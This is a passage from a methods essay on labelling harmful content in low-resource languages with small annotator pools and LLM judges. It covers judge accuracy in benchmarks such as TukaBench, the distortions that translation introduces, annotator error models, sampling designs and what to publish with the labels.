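| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.4% | 7.1% | 6.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.5% | 10.4% | 6.8% | 0.60 |
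| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (70B) | 2.2% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.9% | 7.9% | 1.5% | 0.69 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.14 |

For nine of the 17 models, the identity "politician" changed the most labels. Larger models were not consistently better: the small Qwen model changed fewer labels than several much larger ones and agreed with the students more often. Mistral hardly ever changed its labels, but they matched the students' labels little better than chance, so a team that tested only for stability would have picked one of the worst models.

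Hasan and colleagues also tested four wordings of the gender task: a one-line instruction, a longer description of the goal, a list of bullet points, and instructions with examples. They report that DeepSeek R1 Distill (70B) and OpenAI's o1 changed under 3% of labels between identities with every wording, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite exceeded 26%. These figures need some caution because o1's rate for the same pair of identities is 6.6% in the main results.

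The models' explanations did not help identify wrong labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity to the students' explanations, almost the same score as far more accurate models received. A human reviewer who reads a fluent explanation before deciding could easily accept a wrong label.

None of the 17 models met the researchers' standard for a human-like annotator. All of them are now old, so the results don't measure what current models can do in Bangla. Changing the assigned identity and rewording the instructions are still easy ways to test any new model judge, because neither needs more human labels.

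### Newer judges in African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer judges on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot help with something harmful. Five chatbots each answered the same 50 prompts in six African languages. For each language, three native speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork labelled every answer as refused, jailbroken (the chatbot gave the harmful help) or deflected (the answer was irrelevant or confused). The table shows how often each judge matched the majority label.

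| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yorùbá | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| Average | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% |

The two newer judges did better than GPT-4.1 in every language except Kiswahili, but only by three or four percentage points on average. The Hausa figures are based on 242 answers, so each has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, and probably more because the answers come from only 50 prompts.

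The Amharic results are worse than they look. Native speakers labeled 63% of the Amharic answers as deflected, so a judge that gave every answer that label would have done about as well as these three judges. The native speakers also found the Amharic answers hard to label. In 14% of cases, all three speakers chose different labels, and the researchers left those answers out of the comparison.

GPT-4.1's errors as a judge may also make chatbots look safer than they are. It labelled 61% of GPT-4o's answers to all the harmful prompts in the African languages as refusals. On the 50 prompts that native speakers also checked, they counted only 22% of GPT-4o's answers as refusals. For all five chatbots, GPT-4.1's figure was at least 22 percentage points higher than the native speakers'. GPT-4.1 probably often mistakes harmful or confused answers for refusals, though the 50 prompts may have been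 harder for a chatbot to recognise as harmful.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, gives a more favourable result. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers that GPT-4o had judged, and Cohen's kappa between the model and the annotators averaged 0.63 across languages. GPT-4.1's 69.5% agreement in Hausa would correspond to a kappa of about 0.5 if it used the three labels roughly as often as the people did. The *IndicSafe* annotators' guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's instructions. This removes disagreement about definitions, but the annotators and the model would both miss any harm the definitions left out.

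*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models detect rule-breaking conversations in English and in African languages. The benchmark is based on questions written by African professionals such as doctors, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote safety rules for each question, two other models wrote conversations that obeyed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put everything into African languages. Seven general-purpose models then had to decide which conversations broke the rules. Their F1 scores ranged from 94 to 99 out of 100 in English, but from 65 to 81 when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language.

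Six of the seven models did better when only the conversation was translated and the rules stayed in English. Llama-3.3, for example, scored 88 this way and 77 when the rules were translated too. Some of the drop from English may come from bad translations. A sentence that broke a rule in English might no longer break it once translated, which would make the original label wrong.

### Government tests in ten languages

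*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government offices, led by Singapore. Two models answered prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who then checked the answers disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was at most 5% in Cantonese, English, Malay and Kiswahili.

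It's surprising that disagreement was highest in Japanese and near its lowest in Kiswahili, because far more Japanese text is available for training models. But low disagreement can be misleading when most answers are acceptable. Averaged over languages, people found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's, so a judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with them on about 21% of answers. That is only slightly more than the actual judge did in Japanese.

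The judge's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The chatbot explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. For Cantonese, the Canadian team found that the judge accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas as long as they contained no detailed steps.

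The checking procedure may have made the judge look better. Annotators had to write down a reason whenever they differed from the judge, so agreeing was less work. In a later test of AI agents, which included Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi, annotators could consult the verdicts of two judge models while they worked (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). An annotator who is unsure about an answer may well pass it if both models did. That test also counted disagreement only on whether an agent passed or failed. If an annotator rated a fraud as partly carried out and the judge rated it as completed, the two counted as agreeing.

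Local annotators also had limited influence over what counted as harm. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that in the ten-language test, Kenya's team labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, while Singapore built the testing software and wrote the annotation guide. The institutes discussed the harm categories together, but if the list had left out a harm that matters in Kenya, the omission would not have lowered the measured agreement.

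### Judging a post from its translation

Translation lets a project use the large pool of English annotators. A leaked document from 2022 describes Facebook running borderline posts through Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could decide on them. Lien and Vishwanath (2025), in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, took four Mandarin posts from the document. They asked people in Taiwan whether the originals broke a platform's rules, and people in the United States whether the English versions did.

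| English version | Meaning according to the researchers | Version that more people thought broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Monkey" | "You go die" | Mandarin |
| "Thief" | "Devious woman" | Mandarin |
| "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | An insult to zhentou, the troupes that perform in temple parades | Mandarin, but the difference was not significant |
| "Die loyal fans" | "Dead Chung's fans" | English |

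In the first case, translation removed the hostility, so an English reader who sees only "monkey" has no reason to suspect that the original was a death wish. In the last case, translation made the phrase sound more hostile than it was. The Mandarin usually means "die-hard fans", which would explain why readers in Taiwan minded it less. The meaning in the table came from one native speaker on the research team, so the study itself depended on a single person's reading.

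The experiment can't separate the effect of translation from differences between Americans and Taiwanese. A third group reading accurate English translations would have helped. The two samples also differed in quality. The researchers dropped anyone who objected to two or more plainly harmless posts, which removed 36% of the English-language respondents but only 12% of the Mandarin-language ones, leaving 175 and 88 people respectively. Four posts are too few to estimate how often translation changes a judgment, and machine translation has improved since 2022, but the examples show how the errors happen.

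Better translation software won't recover every coded meaning. A fluent translation of "asalimiwe" is still "let them be greeted", which gives an English reader no hint that Kenyans used the word as a call for doxxing. A translator can add a note only if they already know the code, and in that case the project might as well ask them for a harm label.

Translation also tends to be worst where annotators are scarcest. In *UbuntuGuard*, another model scored the translations, and the translated rules averaged 93 out of 100 in Swahili, 66 in Hausa and 43 in Igbo. Onuoha and colleagues highlight the gap between Swahili and Hausa in their audit. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every pair of rules and conversation in which either part scored too low, which cut the Igbo test set from 388 pairs to 98. That's better than keeping bad translations, but the remaining pairs are the ones that are easy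 for software to translate, and they probably contain less slang and fewer local references.

### Fluent speakers from elsewhere

People who have emigrated, or who speak a neighbouring dialect, can read the original but may not know recent slang, local law or current events. Mandarin posts present this problem even when no translation is needed. Lien and Vishwanath cite a Facebook policy manager who said that most reviewers of Mandarin posts worked in Singapore, although many of the posts came from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

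The Canadian part of the ten-language test is a rare documented case of judging from abroad. The team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts stopped working as tests. One was meant to be a harmful request about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but copying it was legal where the annotators lived because its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend choosing the region and audience before writing the prompts. An annotator in Toronto can apply Hong Kong norms if the guidelines explain them, but needs to know which norms to apply.

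Annotators who live abroad can have some advantages. In the Tigray study, an expert living abroad recognised "Clean the cockroaches" as genocidal, while one who had been in Tigray missed it. Emigrants may also be safer from reprisals and less dependent on the university or organisation that supplied the other annotators. But a war often drives out one side more than the other, so a diaspora can be as politically one-sided as a local pool. Emigrants may also make the same errors as people at home if they follow the same news outlets and activists.

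In the earlier example of three annotators from one social circle, each was right on 80% of posts, and on half the posts all three followed one shared judgment. The table shows the effect of replacing one of them with an outsider whose errors are unrelated to the others'.

| Third annotator | Majority is right | Unanimous labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the same circle, right on 80% | 84.8% | 13.7% |
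| Outsider, right on 80% | 84.8% | 4.0% |
| Outsider, right on 65% | 82.4% | 8.2% |

Adding the outsider doesn't improve the majority vote, because the two insiders outvote the outsider whenever they agree. But it makes unanimous labels much less likely to be wrong, even if the outsider is noticeably less accurate than the insiders. An outsider's disagreement is therefore more useful as a reason to review a post than as one vote of three. The same would apply to a language model, provided its errors were unrelated to the annotators'.

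### Checking a substitute against a scarce pool

To test a substitute, a project has to compare its labels with others, usually those of the same few annotators it was supposed to relieve. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers to report whether they ran human evaluation in each language, at least on part of the data, and whether they recorded how they chose the evaluators and any conflicts of interest. This is sensible advice, but in a language with three qualified people, the evaluation will reflect whatever those three have in common.

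Suppose the majority label of a small pool is right on 85% of posts, and there are only two possible labels.

| Judge | Judge is right | Judge agrees with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 85% |
| Makes few errors, unrelated to the pool's | 90% | 78% |
| Makes more errors, unrelated to the pool's | 80% | 71% |
| Copies the pool, including its errors | 85% | 100% |

The judge that copies the pool gets a perfect score, while a more accurate one gets 78%. A project that picks its judge by agreement would choose the copy, and training a model on the pool's own labels pushes it towards copying them. So when judges in TukaBench match the native speakers' majority only about 70% of the time in Hausa, some of the disagreements may be the native speakers' errors. It would help to know how often a fourth native speaker matches the same majority. If that figure were also about 70%,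 the model would be doing as well as an extra person on this measure.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either, because they often make the same errors, as Kohli's nine judges did in English. Only people who know the language could tell whether the models are making the same errors in it.

The size of the check also matters. For *UbuntuGuard*, one native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá reviewed 20 translated pairs, and Abdullahi and colleagues compared these judgments with the automatic quality scores. Suppose a reviewer agreed with the automatic verdict on 18 of 20 pairs, or 90%. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 points, and a 95% interval that extends above 100%, which is impossible. An exact calculation avoids this by finding the true agreement rates that could plausibly produce 18 matches in 20 pairs.

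| Agreements out of 20 | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 16 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 18 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

Even if the reviewer accepts every verdict in the sample, they could still reject one in six overall. Narrowing the interval around a 90% acceptance rate to about five points either side would take roughly 140 pairs. These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of pairs, not from the choice of reviewer.

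The researchers used the reviews to find the quality score above which translations kept their meaning, and settled on 70 out of 100. If the scores of the 20 pairs per language were spread evenly from 0 to 100, only four would have fallen between 60 and 80, where the cut-off had to be decided.

Abdullahi and colleagues then applied the same threshold to seven languages that had no reviewer, and they acknowledge that it may not suit every language. The Ewe translations, for example, scored about 95, high enough for every pair to pass. Yet when the rules were in English and the conversations in Ewe, models misclassified 41% of the conversations, more than in any other language. The models may be poor at Ewe, or the automatic scores may overstate the quality of the translations. A few days of review by an Ewe speaker would help determine which.

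### The best case for using models

Models can apply a rule more consistently than tired annotators can. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 English news comments twice, and only 2.4% of its decisions changed. In the ten-language test, Vij and colleagues found that human annotators sometimes changed their judgments when they saw the same prompt again.

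Consistency also makes a model's errors systematic. In the full set of 1.25 million comments, Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you", but 51% of those that contained it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku marked "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study over-flagged comments containing "you" to some extent.

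Agreement scores didn't reveal this bias. On a smaller sample, Haiku's ratings agreed with the crowd's labels better than those of Google's Gemma did (kappas of 0.31 and 0.26). But replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity appeared to rise with depth in Haiku's ratings, while it fell in both the crowd's labels and Gemma's ratings. The study found the pattern because it had human labels for more than a million English comments. A similar bias in Hausa or Tigrinya would be much harder to discover.

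Models can also reduce how much abuse people read, but how much depends on how a project uses them. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are harmful, and a model flags 80% of the harmful posts and 10% of the rest. If people review everything it flags, they read 1,350 posts instead of 10,000. But 400 of those are harmful, so people still read four-fifths of the abuse, and it makes up about 30% of what they see instead of 5%. To reduce exposure substantially, a project has to let the model classify the obvious cases without human review and have people read only the doubtful ones.

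Sending doubtful cases to people is probably the best use of a judge that is right most of the time. Vij and colleagues suggest developing ways to flag borderline cases automatically for human review. In their results, however, the judge's most common mistake was to accept harmful answers that began with a warning. If the judge is confident about those answers, it won't flag them, and it also won't flag coded insults that it doesn't recognise. People therefore also need to read some of the text that the judge labels harmless.

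A project that only measures how common harm is, or whether it is rising, doesn't need every label to be right. Yue and Vance use a model's scores to choose which comments people should label, then use the human labels to correct the model's overall estimate. Because they know each comment's chance of selection, the corrected estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. A thousand human labels were enough to reject Haiku's false finding that toxicity rises with depth. Three annotators could produce that many in any language, but the method assumes their labels are correct. It would remove the model's bias against the word "you", but it would not correct for a slur that all three annotators had missed.

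## How should a few annotators' hours be spent and their labels reported?

Suppose three annotators can make 6,000 judgments each, or 18,000 in total. This would take six days at the commercial quota of up to 1,000 items a day, or 30 weeks under the limit of 200 texts a week in *HarmPot*. Either way, the project has to choose between covering more posts and collecting more labels for each post.

All three annotators could label the same 6,000 posts. They could instead all label the same 1,500 posts and divide another 13,500 among themselves, covering 15,000 in total. A third option is to divide the posts as in the second, but have the other two annotators also label any post that a single reader marks harmful, with the majority deciding.

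The table assumes that 5% of posts are harmful, that each annotator recognises 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts, and that their errors are independent.

| Design | Posts covered | Harmful posts labelled harmful | Harmless posts labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels on every post | 6,000 | 269 of 300 | 7 |
| Three labels on 1,500 posts, one on the rest | 15,000 | 607 of 750 | 258 |
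| The same, with two more labels for any post a single reader flags | about 13,600 | 531 of 679 | 11 |

In the second design, about 30% of the harm labels are wrong, because even a small rate of false alarms adds up over thousands of harmless posts. The third design removes nearly all of these errors and still covers more than twice as many posts as the first. However, nobody rechecks a post that its only reader judged harmless. The 1,500 posts with three labels give some idea of how much harm single readers miss.

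The project should divide the single-label posts among the annotators at random. If one person labels every post about religion, nobody can later separate that person's strictness from anything unusual about religious posts.

### Training, testing and measuring prevalence

For training data, labelling new posts usually helps more than labelling the same posts again. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites 2014 work by Lin and colleagues in support. The evidence is mixed when labels are very noisy. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reviews a 2008 study in which repeated labels helped some simple classifiers under heavy noise, and a 2021 study that found the opposite for language models under realistic noise. The third design is a sensible compromise for training because it covers many posts and rechecks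 the rare harm labels.

Dorner and Hardt prove a similar result for test sets. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per post is the best way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. Comparing this with three labels per post gives the intuition. If each label is right with probability q, a majority of three widens the expected gap between the classifiers' scores by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.32 when q is 80% and can't exceed 1.5. Using those labels on three times as many posts, one each, makes the gap easier to distinguish from chance by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

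The proof assumes that each label comes from a new annotator drawn at random. Its conclusion can also fail if the label errors favour the worse classifier, a real danger with a small pool of annotators. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 1,000 test posts, and the better one is right on 600 of them. If the test labels are right 80% of the time, they agree with the better classifier on 560 posts. But suppose the worse classifier learned from the same three annotators and repeats their mistakes, so the labels are right on only 55% of the 600 posts it gets wrong and still on 80% of the other 400. The labels then agree with the better classifier on only 410 posts, and the worse one scores higher.

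Relying on the same people for many posts also makes results less certain than they look. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons of two models using an English toxicity dataset in which the same raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings when they kept each batch and its raters together, but only 500 when they ignored the batches.

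Collecting one label per post is a poor way to measure how good a single classifier is. Under the table's assumptions, if the annotators labelled 18,000 posts once each, a perfect classifier would appear to have 80% precision and 68% recall because the labels contain so many errors. With three labels on each of 6,000 posts, the same classifier would appear to have 90% precision and about 98% recall.

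Prevalence estimates are even more sensitive to false alarms, and labeling more posts wouldn't correct the error. When 5% of posts are harmful, single labels would give an estimate of 5.9% and majority labels 4.6%. But when only 0.29% are harmful, the average in the Twitter audit, single labels would give 2.2%, more than seven times the true figure, and majority labels 0.38%.

In principle, a project can correct the estimate if it knows the annotators' error rates:

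true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false-alarm rate)

For the 5% example, this gives (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 5%. When harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can badly distort the corrected figure. If the project used a false-alarm rate of 2.2% instead of 2%, it would correct an estimated share of 2.2% to about 0.03%, a tenth of the true share. It is safer to have all three annotators read every flagged post and to use the fully labelled sample to estimate what single readers miss.

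### How much a second and third rating add

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of several raters' scores will be from the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater. If r is 0.5, three raters together have a reliability of 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Two have a reliability of 0.67, so the second rater adds twice as much as the third.

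Real labels show a similar decline. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted how one person had labelled the emotion in each turn of a conversation from two other people's labels. In all three datasets they used, seeing the second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as seeing the first. These are emotion labels, so the exact figures may not apply to harm.

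Spearman-Brown assumes the raters' errors are independent, so averaging shrinks them. A reliability of 0.5 means half the variance in one person's scores is common to all raters. Suppose this half is 50 units, of which 20 come from the raters' shared background and 30 from differences between posts that other speakers would also see.

| Raters from the same circle | Reliability predicted by Spearman-Brown | Reliability across circles |
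|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Averaging reduces the 50 units of individual error but not the 20 shared units, so reliability across circles cannot exceed 30/(30 + 20), or 0.60. The effective number of annotators expresses the same loss as a count of people. A project that quotes a Spearman-Brown figure should say that the figure predicts agreement with more raters from the same source.

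### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one equal weight. The Dawid-Skene model, which two statisticians proposed in 1979, estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error and weights their labels accordingly. It doesn't need any correct answers to begin with. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take the majority label of each post as a provisional answer.
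2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers to estimate how often they recognise harmful posts and how often they wrongly flag harmless ones. Estimate the overall share of harmful posts too.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each post is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each post according to its probability, until the estimates settle.

Suppose the model estimates that 10% of posts are harmful. Annotator A recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, while B and C each recognise 60% and wrongly flag 5%. A marks a post harmful and the other two don't. The model compares two products:

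- harmful: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0144
- harmless: 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0081

The probability of harm is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0081), or 64%, so A's label outweighs the other two. If B had been the only one to flag the post, the probability would have been about 5%.

The model can estimate accuracy without correct answers because independent annotators can agree often only if they are usually right. This is easiest to see in the simplest version, where each person has a single accuracy for all posts. For each pair, take twice the agreement rate minus 1, and call it c. Then, provided everyone does better than chance:

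accuracy of A = (1 + √(c for A and B × c for A and C / c for B and C)) / 2

If every pair agrees on 68% of posts, each c is 0.36 and the formula gives an accuracy of 80%. The method requires at least three annotators because two provide only one agreement rate for estimating two accuracies. ALTO's usual two labels per post would not be enough.

The same formula shows why the model overestimates accuracy when annotators share errors. In the earlier example of three annotators who followed one shared judgment on half the posts, each pair agreed on 84%, so Dawid-Skene would put their accuracy at 91% instead of the true 80%. No analysis of the labels alone can distinguish these annotators from three independent ones who are right on 91%, because both trios produce the same pattern of labels. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the model's independence assumption simplifies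 reality but has proved very useful. That assumption is much less safe when all the annotators come from one department.

The Dawid-Skene model can also underestimate the accuracy of the most knowledgeable annotator. Suppose two annotators from the same circle agree on 90% of posts, and an outsider agrees with each of them on 60%. The model would estimate the insiders' accuracy at 95% and the outsider's at 61%, even if many of the disagreements concern slurs that only the outsider understands. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene where annotators have different systematic biases. In a small pool, the model's estimates are better used to choose posts for discussion than to overrule an annotator automatically.

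### When there are too few posts to estimate error rates

The full model needs two error rates per annotator with two labels, six with three labels, and 30 with six. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the model often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns as real differences between annotators. If 5% of the 1,500 fully labelled posts are harmful, the estimate of how often each annotator recognises harm is based on only about 75 posts.

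A hierarchical Bayesian version estimates the annotators' error rates together and pulls estimates based on little data towards the group average. Suppose the group recognises 80% of harmful posts on average, and the model gives this average the weight of 20 posts. An annotator who recognised two of five harmful posts would get an estimate of (2 + 16) / (5 + 20), or 72%, instead of 40%. If the annotator had recognised 80 of 200, the estimate would be 44%, because 200 posts provide much stronger evidence of a low recognition rate than five do.

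These models also give a range for each estimate, which is useful when there is little data. But when the group average comes from only three annotators, the results depend heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions. The project should check whether other reasonable assumptions change the labels.

Another extension, GLAD, estimates each post's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. It calculates the chance of a correct label as 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease)). Because GLAD infers difficulty from disagreement, a post will look easy if all three annotators miss a slur and label it harmless. The hierarchical version has the same problem and would give a high probability that the post is harmless, with a narrow range around it.

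### Choosing which posts to label

Active learning can make the single-label part of the budget more useful for training. For ALTO, Zhang and colleagues began with 50 to 100 varied posts per language. They then favoured posts that a model was unsure about and posts that differed from those already labelled. One aim was to spare annotators from reading more abuse than necessary.

In the 18,000-judgment example, active learning could choose the 13,500 single-label posts. Posts that confuse a classifier are often hard for people too, so single labels on them will be less reliable than on ordinary posts. Some posts should come from other sources, such as community reports or random selection, to catch coded insults that the classifier doesn't recognise. Posts chosen by active learning can't be used directly to estimate prevalence.

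The 1,500 posts with three labels need a different sampling method, because at a prevalence of 0.29%, a purely random sample of that size would contain about four harmful posts. The project could take more posts from those with high classifier scores and fewer from the rest, and record each post's chance of selection. Weighting each post by one divided by that chance then corrects for the uneven sampling.

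### Reference posts for a second circle

A second circle can reveal errors that no statistical model can find in the first circle's labels. The project could ask two people from another city, institution or side of the conflict to label 300 of the same posts, under the same guidelines and without seeing the existing labels. This would take 600 judgments, about 3% of the original budget.

About half of these reference posts should be ones that the first pool unanimously called harmless, because any harms the whole pool missed will be among them. If the second circle would recognise a harm in 2% of such posts, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The other half can be posts that the first pool disagreed about or unanimously called harmful.

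The comparison needs a baseline, since two people from the same circle also disagree. If members of the same circle disagree on 12% of these posts and members of different circles disagree on 20%, the difference of eight percentage points is a first estimate of the effect of belonging to different circles. With 300 posts, the 20% figure alone has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

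When the second circle of annotators finds harm that the first missed, both should give their reasons, and the first should relabel similar posts if the explanation is sound. The project can also repeat some reference posts in later batches to check whether the annotators' standards are changing.

### Single labels after a successful pilot

Projects can avoid many repeat judgments by having several people label a small pilot, then assigning one person to each remaining item if agreement is high. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harm is not Universal* for AI-generated images of people who are blind or have low vision and people with dwarfism. The guidelines defined six harms for each community, such as showing blind people in blindfolds or adults with dwarfism as children.

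Three experts labelled 100 images for each community. Cohen's kappa for whether an image was harmful at all was 0.65 for blindness and 0.97 for dwarfism. One expert then labelled each of the 2,400 images in the full dataset. The five experts were researchers who had worked closely with the communities, and the team chose them to spare community members from seeing offensive images.

Single labelling looks reasonable for the overall dwarfism judgment. For blindness, the average pair of experts disagreed on 16% of the pilot images. At that rate, using a different expert would have changed about 190 of the 1,200 labels. The pilot was also small, so the 95% interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.49 to 0.81 by the approximate formula for two annotators.

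The case is much weaker for individual harms.

| Harm | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness: distorted bodies | 88% | 0.41 |
| Blindness: inappropriate eye coverings | 96% | 0.80 |
| Blindness: wrong kind of walking stick | 96% | 0.00 |
| Dwarfism: nobody with dwarfism shown | 96% | 0.91 |
| Dwarfism: adults shown as children | 97% | 0.22 |

The walking-stick figures are consistent with one expert marking six images and the other two marking none. Whether an image received this label in the full dataset could therefore depend on which expert saw it. For four of the six dwarfism harms, the experts agreed on every image and kappa couldn't be calculated, presumably because none of them marked any. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence that they would recognise those harms consistently.

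The pilot also provides a benchmark for models. When Xu and colleagues treated one expert's labels as correct and scored another's against them, the average F1 was 0.77 for blindness and 0.98 for dwarfism. GPT-4o reached 0.50 and 0.78 with the best prompting methods. Without the experts' scores, a reader might assume that 1.0 was achievable for blindness.

A project that plans to move to one label per post should decide this separately for each harm, and only after the pilot contains a few dozen examples of that harm. It should also keep having several people label the same random share of later posts, because agreement in an early pilot can reflect a standard that the annotators later abandon, as the Myanmar annotators did.

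### Why three people cannot measure polarization

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that attributing polarization takes up to 20 annotators per comment, and adding more improved their results only slightly. The estimate is only a rough guide, because just two of their datasets, both about the safety of AI conversations, had as many as 20 labels per item.

Their measure compares the height of a second peak in the ratings with the height of the main peak. It is undefined for two raters and, by their account, barely useful for three. Adding up ratings across comments doesn't solve this, because opposite disagreements on different comments can cancel out.

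With yes-or-no labels, three people can only be unanimous or split two to one.

| Speakers who find the post harmful | Chance that three are unanimous | Chance that 20 are unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 20% | 52% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 86% | 36% |

A unanimous trio is therefore weak evidence that speakers agree, and a lone dissenter could represent half of all speakers or one in twenty.

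Other research supports this. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares how quickly two measures of a model's performance improve with more annotators. With three annotators per item, the model achieved 81% of the possible improvement in matching the overall spread of labels, but only 51% in identifying which items divided people. With 20, the figures were 94% and 89%. In simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the reliable way to compare two models' accuracy with the fewest total labels used one or two per item in four of five datasets. Comparing how well the models matched the full spread of opinion took between 40 and 240 per item.

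Labels from three annotators can show which posts they disagree about and whether one of them is consistently stricter about a subject. Three people are too few to show how many speakers share that annotator's view, or whether it is typical of the annotator's religion or region.

A project that needs this information could recruit 17 more fluent speakers for one short session. If all 20 people labelled the same 50 posts, they would produce 1,000 judgments. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that about 1,000 can be enough to compare models if the balance between items and raters suits the measure. The new recruits would have little training, so their labels would be better evidence of how opinion is divided than of what the guidelines require.

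### What to publish with the labels

Readers need to know how the project produced its labels before they can judge how far to trust them. The entries below describe an invented dataset.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool size and design | Three annotators. All three labelled 1,500 posts, and one labelled each of the other 13,500. |
| Recruitment route | A lecturer recruited all three from one university department. |
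| Relevant background | All three grew up in the north. None is fluent in the southern dialect. |
| Agreement in this language | Cohen's kappa was 0.66, 0.62 and 0.53 for the three pairs, with an average of 0.60 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.68). All three marked 40 of the 130 posts that at least one marked. |
| Individual labels | A file gives each person's label before discussion, and the final label. |

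"Relevant background" should cover anything that could plausibly affect the labels. For posts about a war, this might be the annotators' region, ethnicity and political work, while age might matter more for slang. Reporting only that the annotators were "native speakers" omits most of the background readers need.

The project can calculate the interval simply by bootstrapping. It draws 1,500 posts at random from the 1,500 with three labels, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average kappa. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The project should state that this interval doesn't account for how kappa might change with different annotators. Resampling the annotators as well does little with a pool of three, because every sample is drawn from the same three people.

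Publishing each annotator's labels lets other researchers run Dawid-Skene, check for an unusually strict annotator or combine the votes another way. Jha tried to compare annotator pools in four preference datasets but could use only two, because one of the others had a single participant per conversation and the other was released only as combined scores. Jha also found that three LLM judges agreed with crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with experts. A claim that a model "agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete without a description of the annotators.

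### Protecting three identifiable people

In a three-person pool, replacing names with codes does little to protect annotators. Suppose a paper thanks its three annotators by name and reports that one is from Tigray. If the label file lists a region for each code, anyone who knows the three can find every label the Tigrayan annotator gave. Even if the file omits regions, a colleague who remembers how one annotator labelled a particular post may work out their code and then read thousands of their other judgments. In a conflict, these could include a judgment that a militia's statement was incitement.

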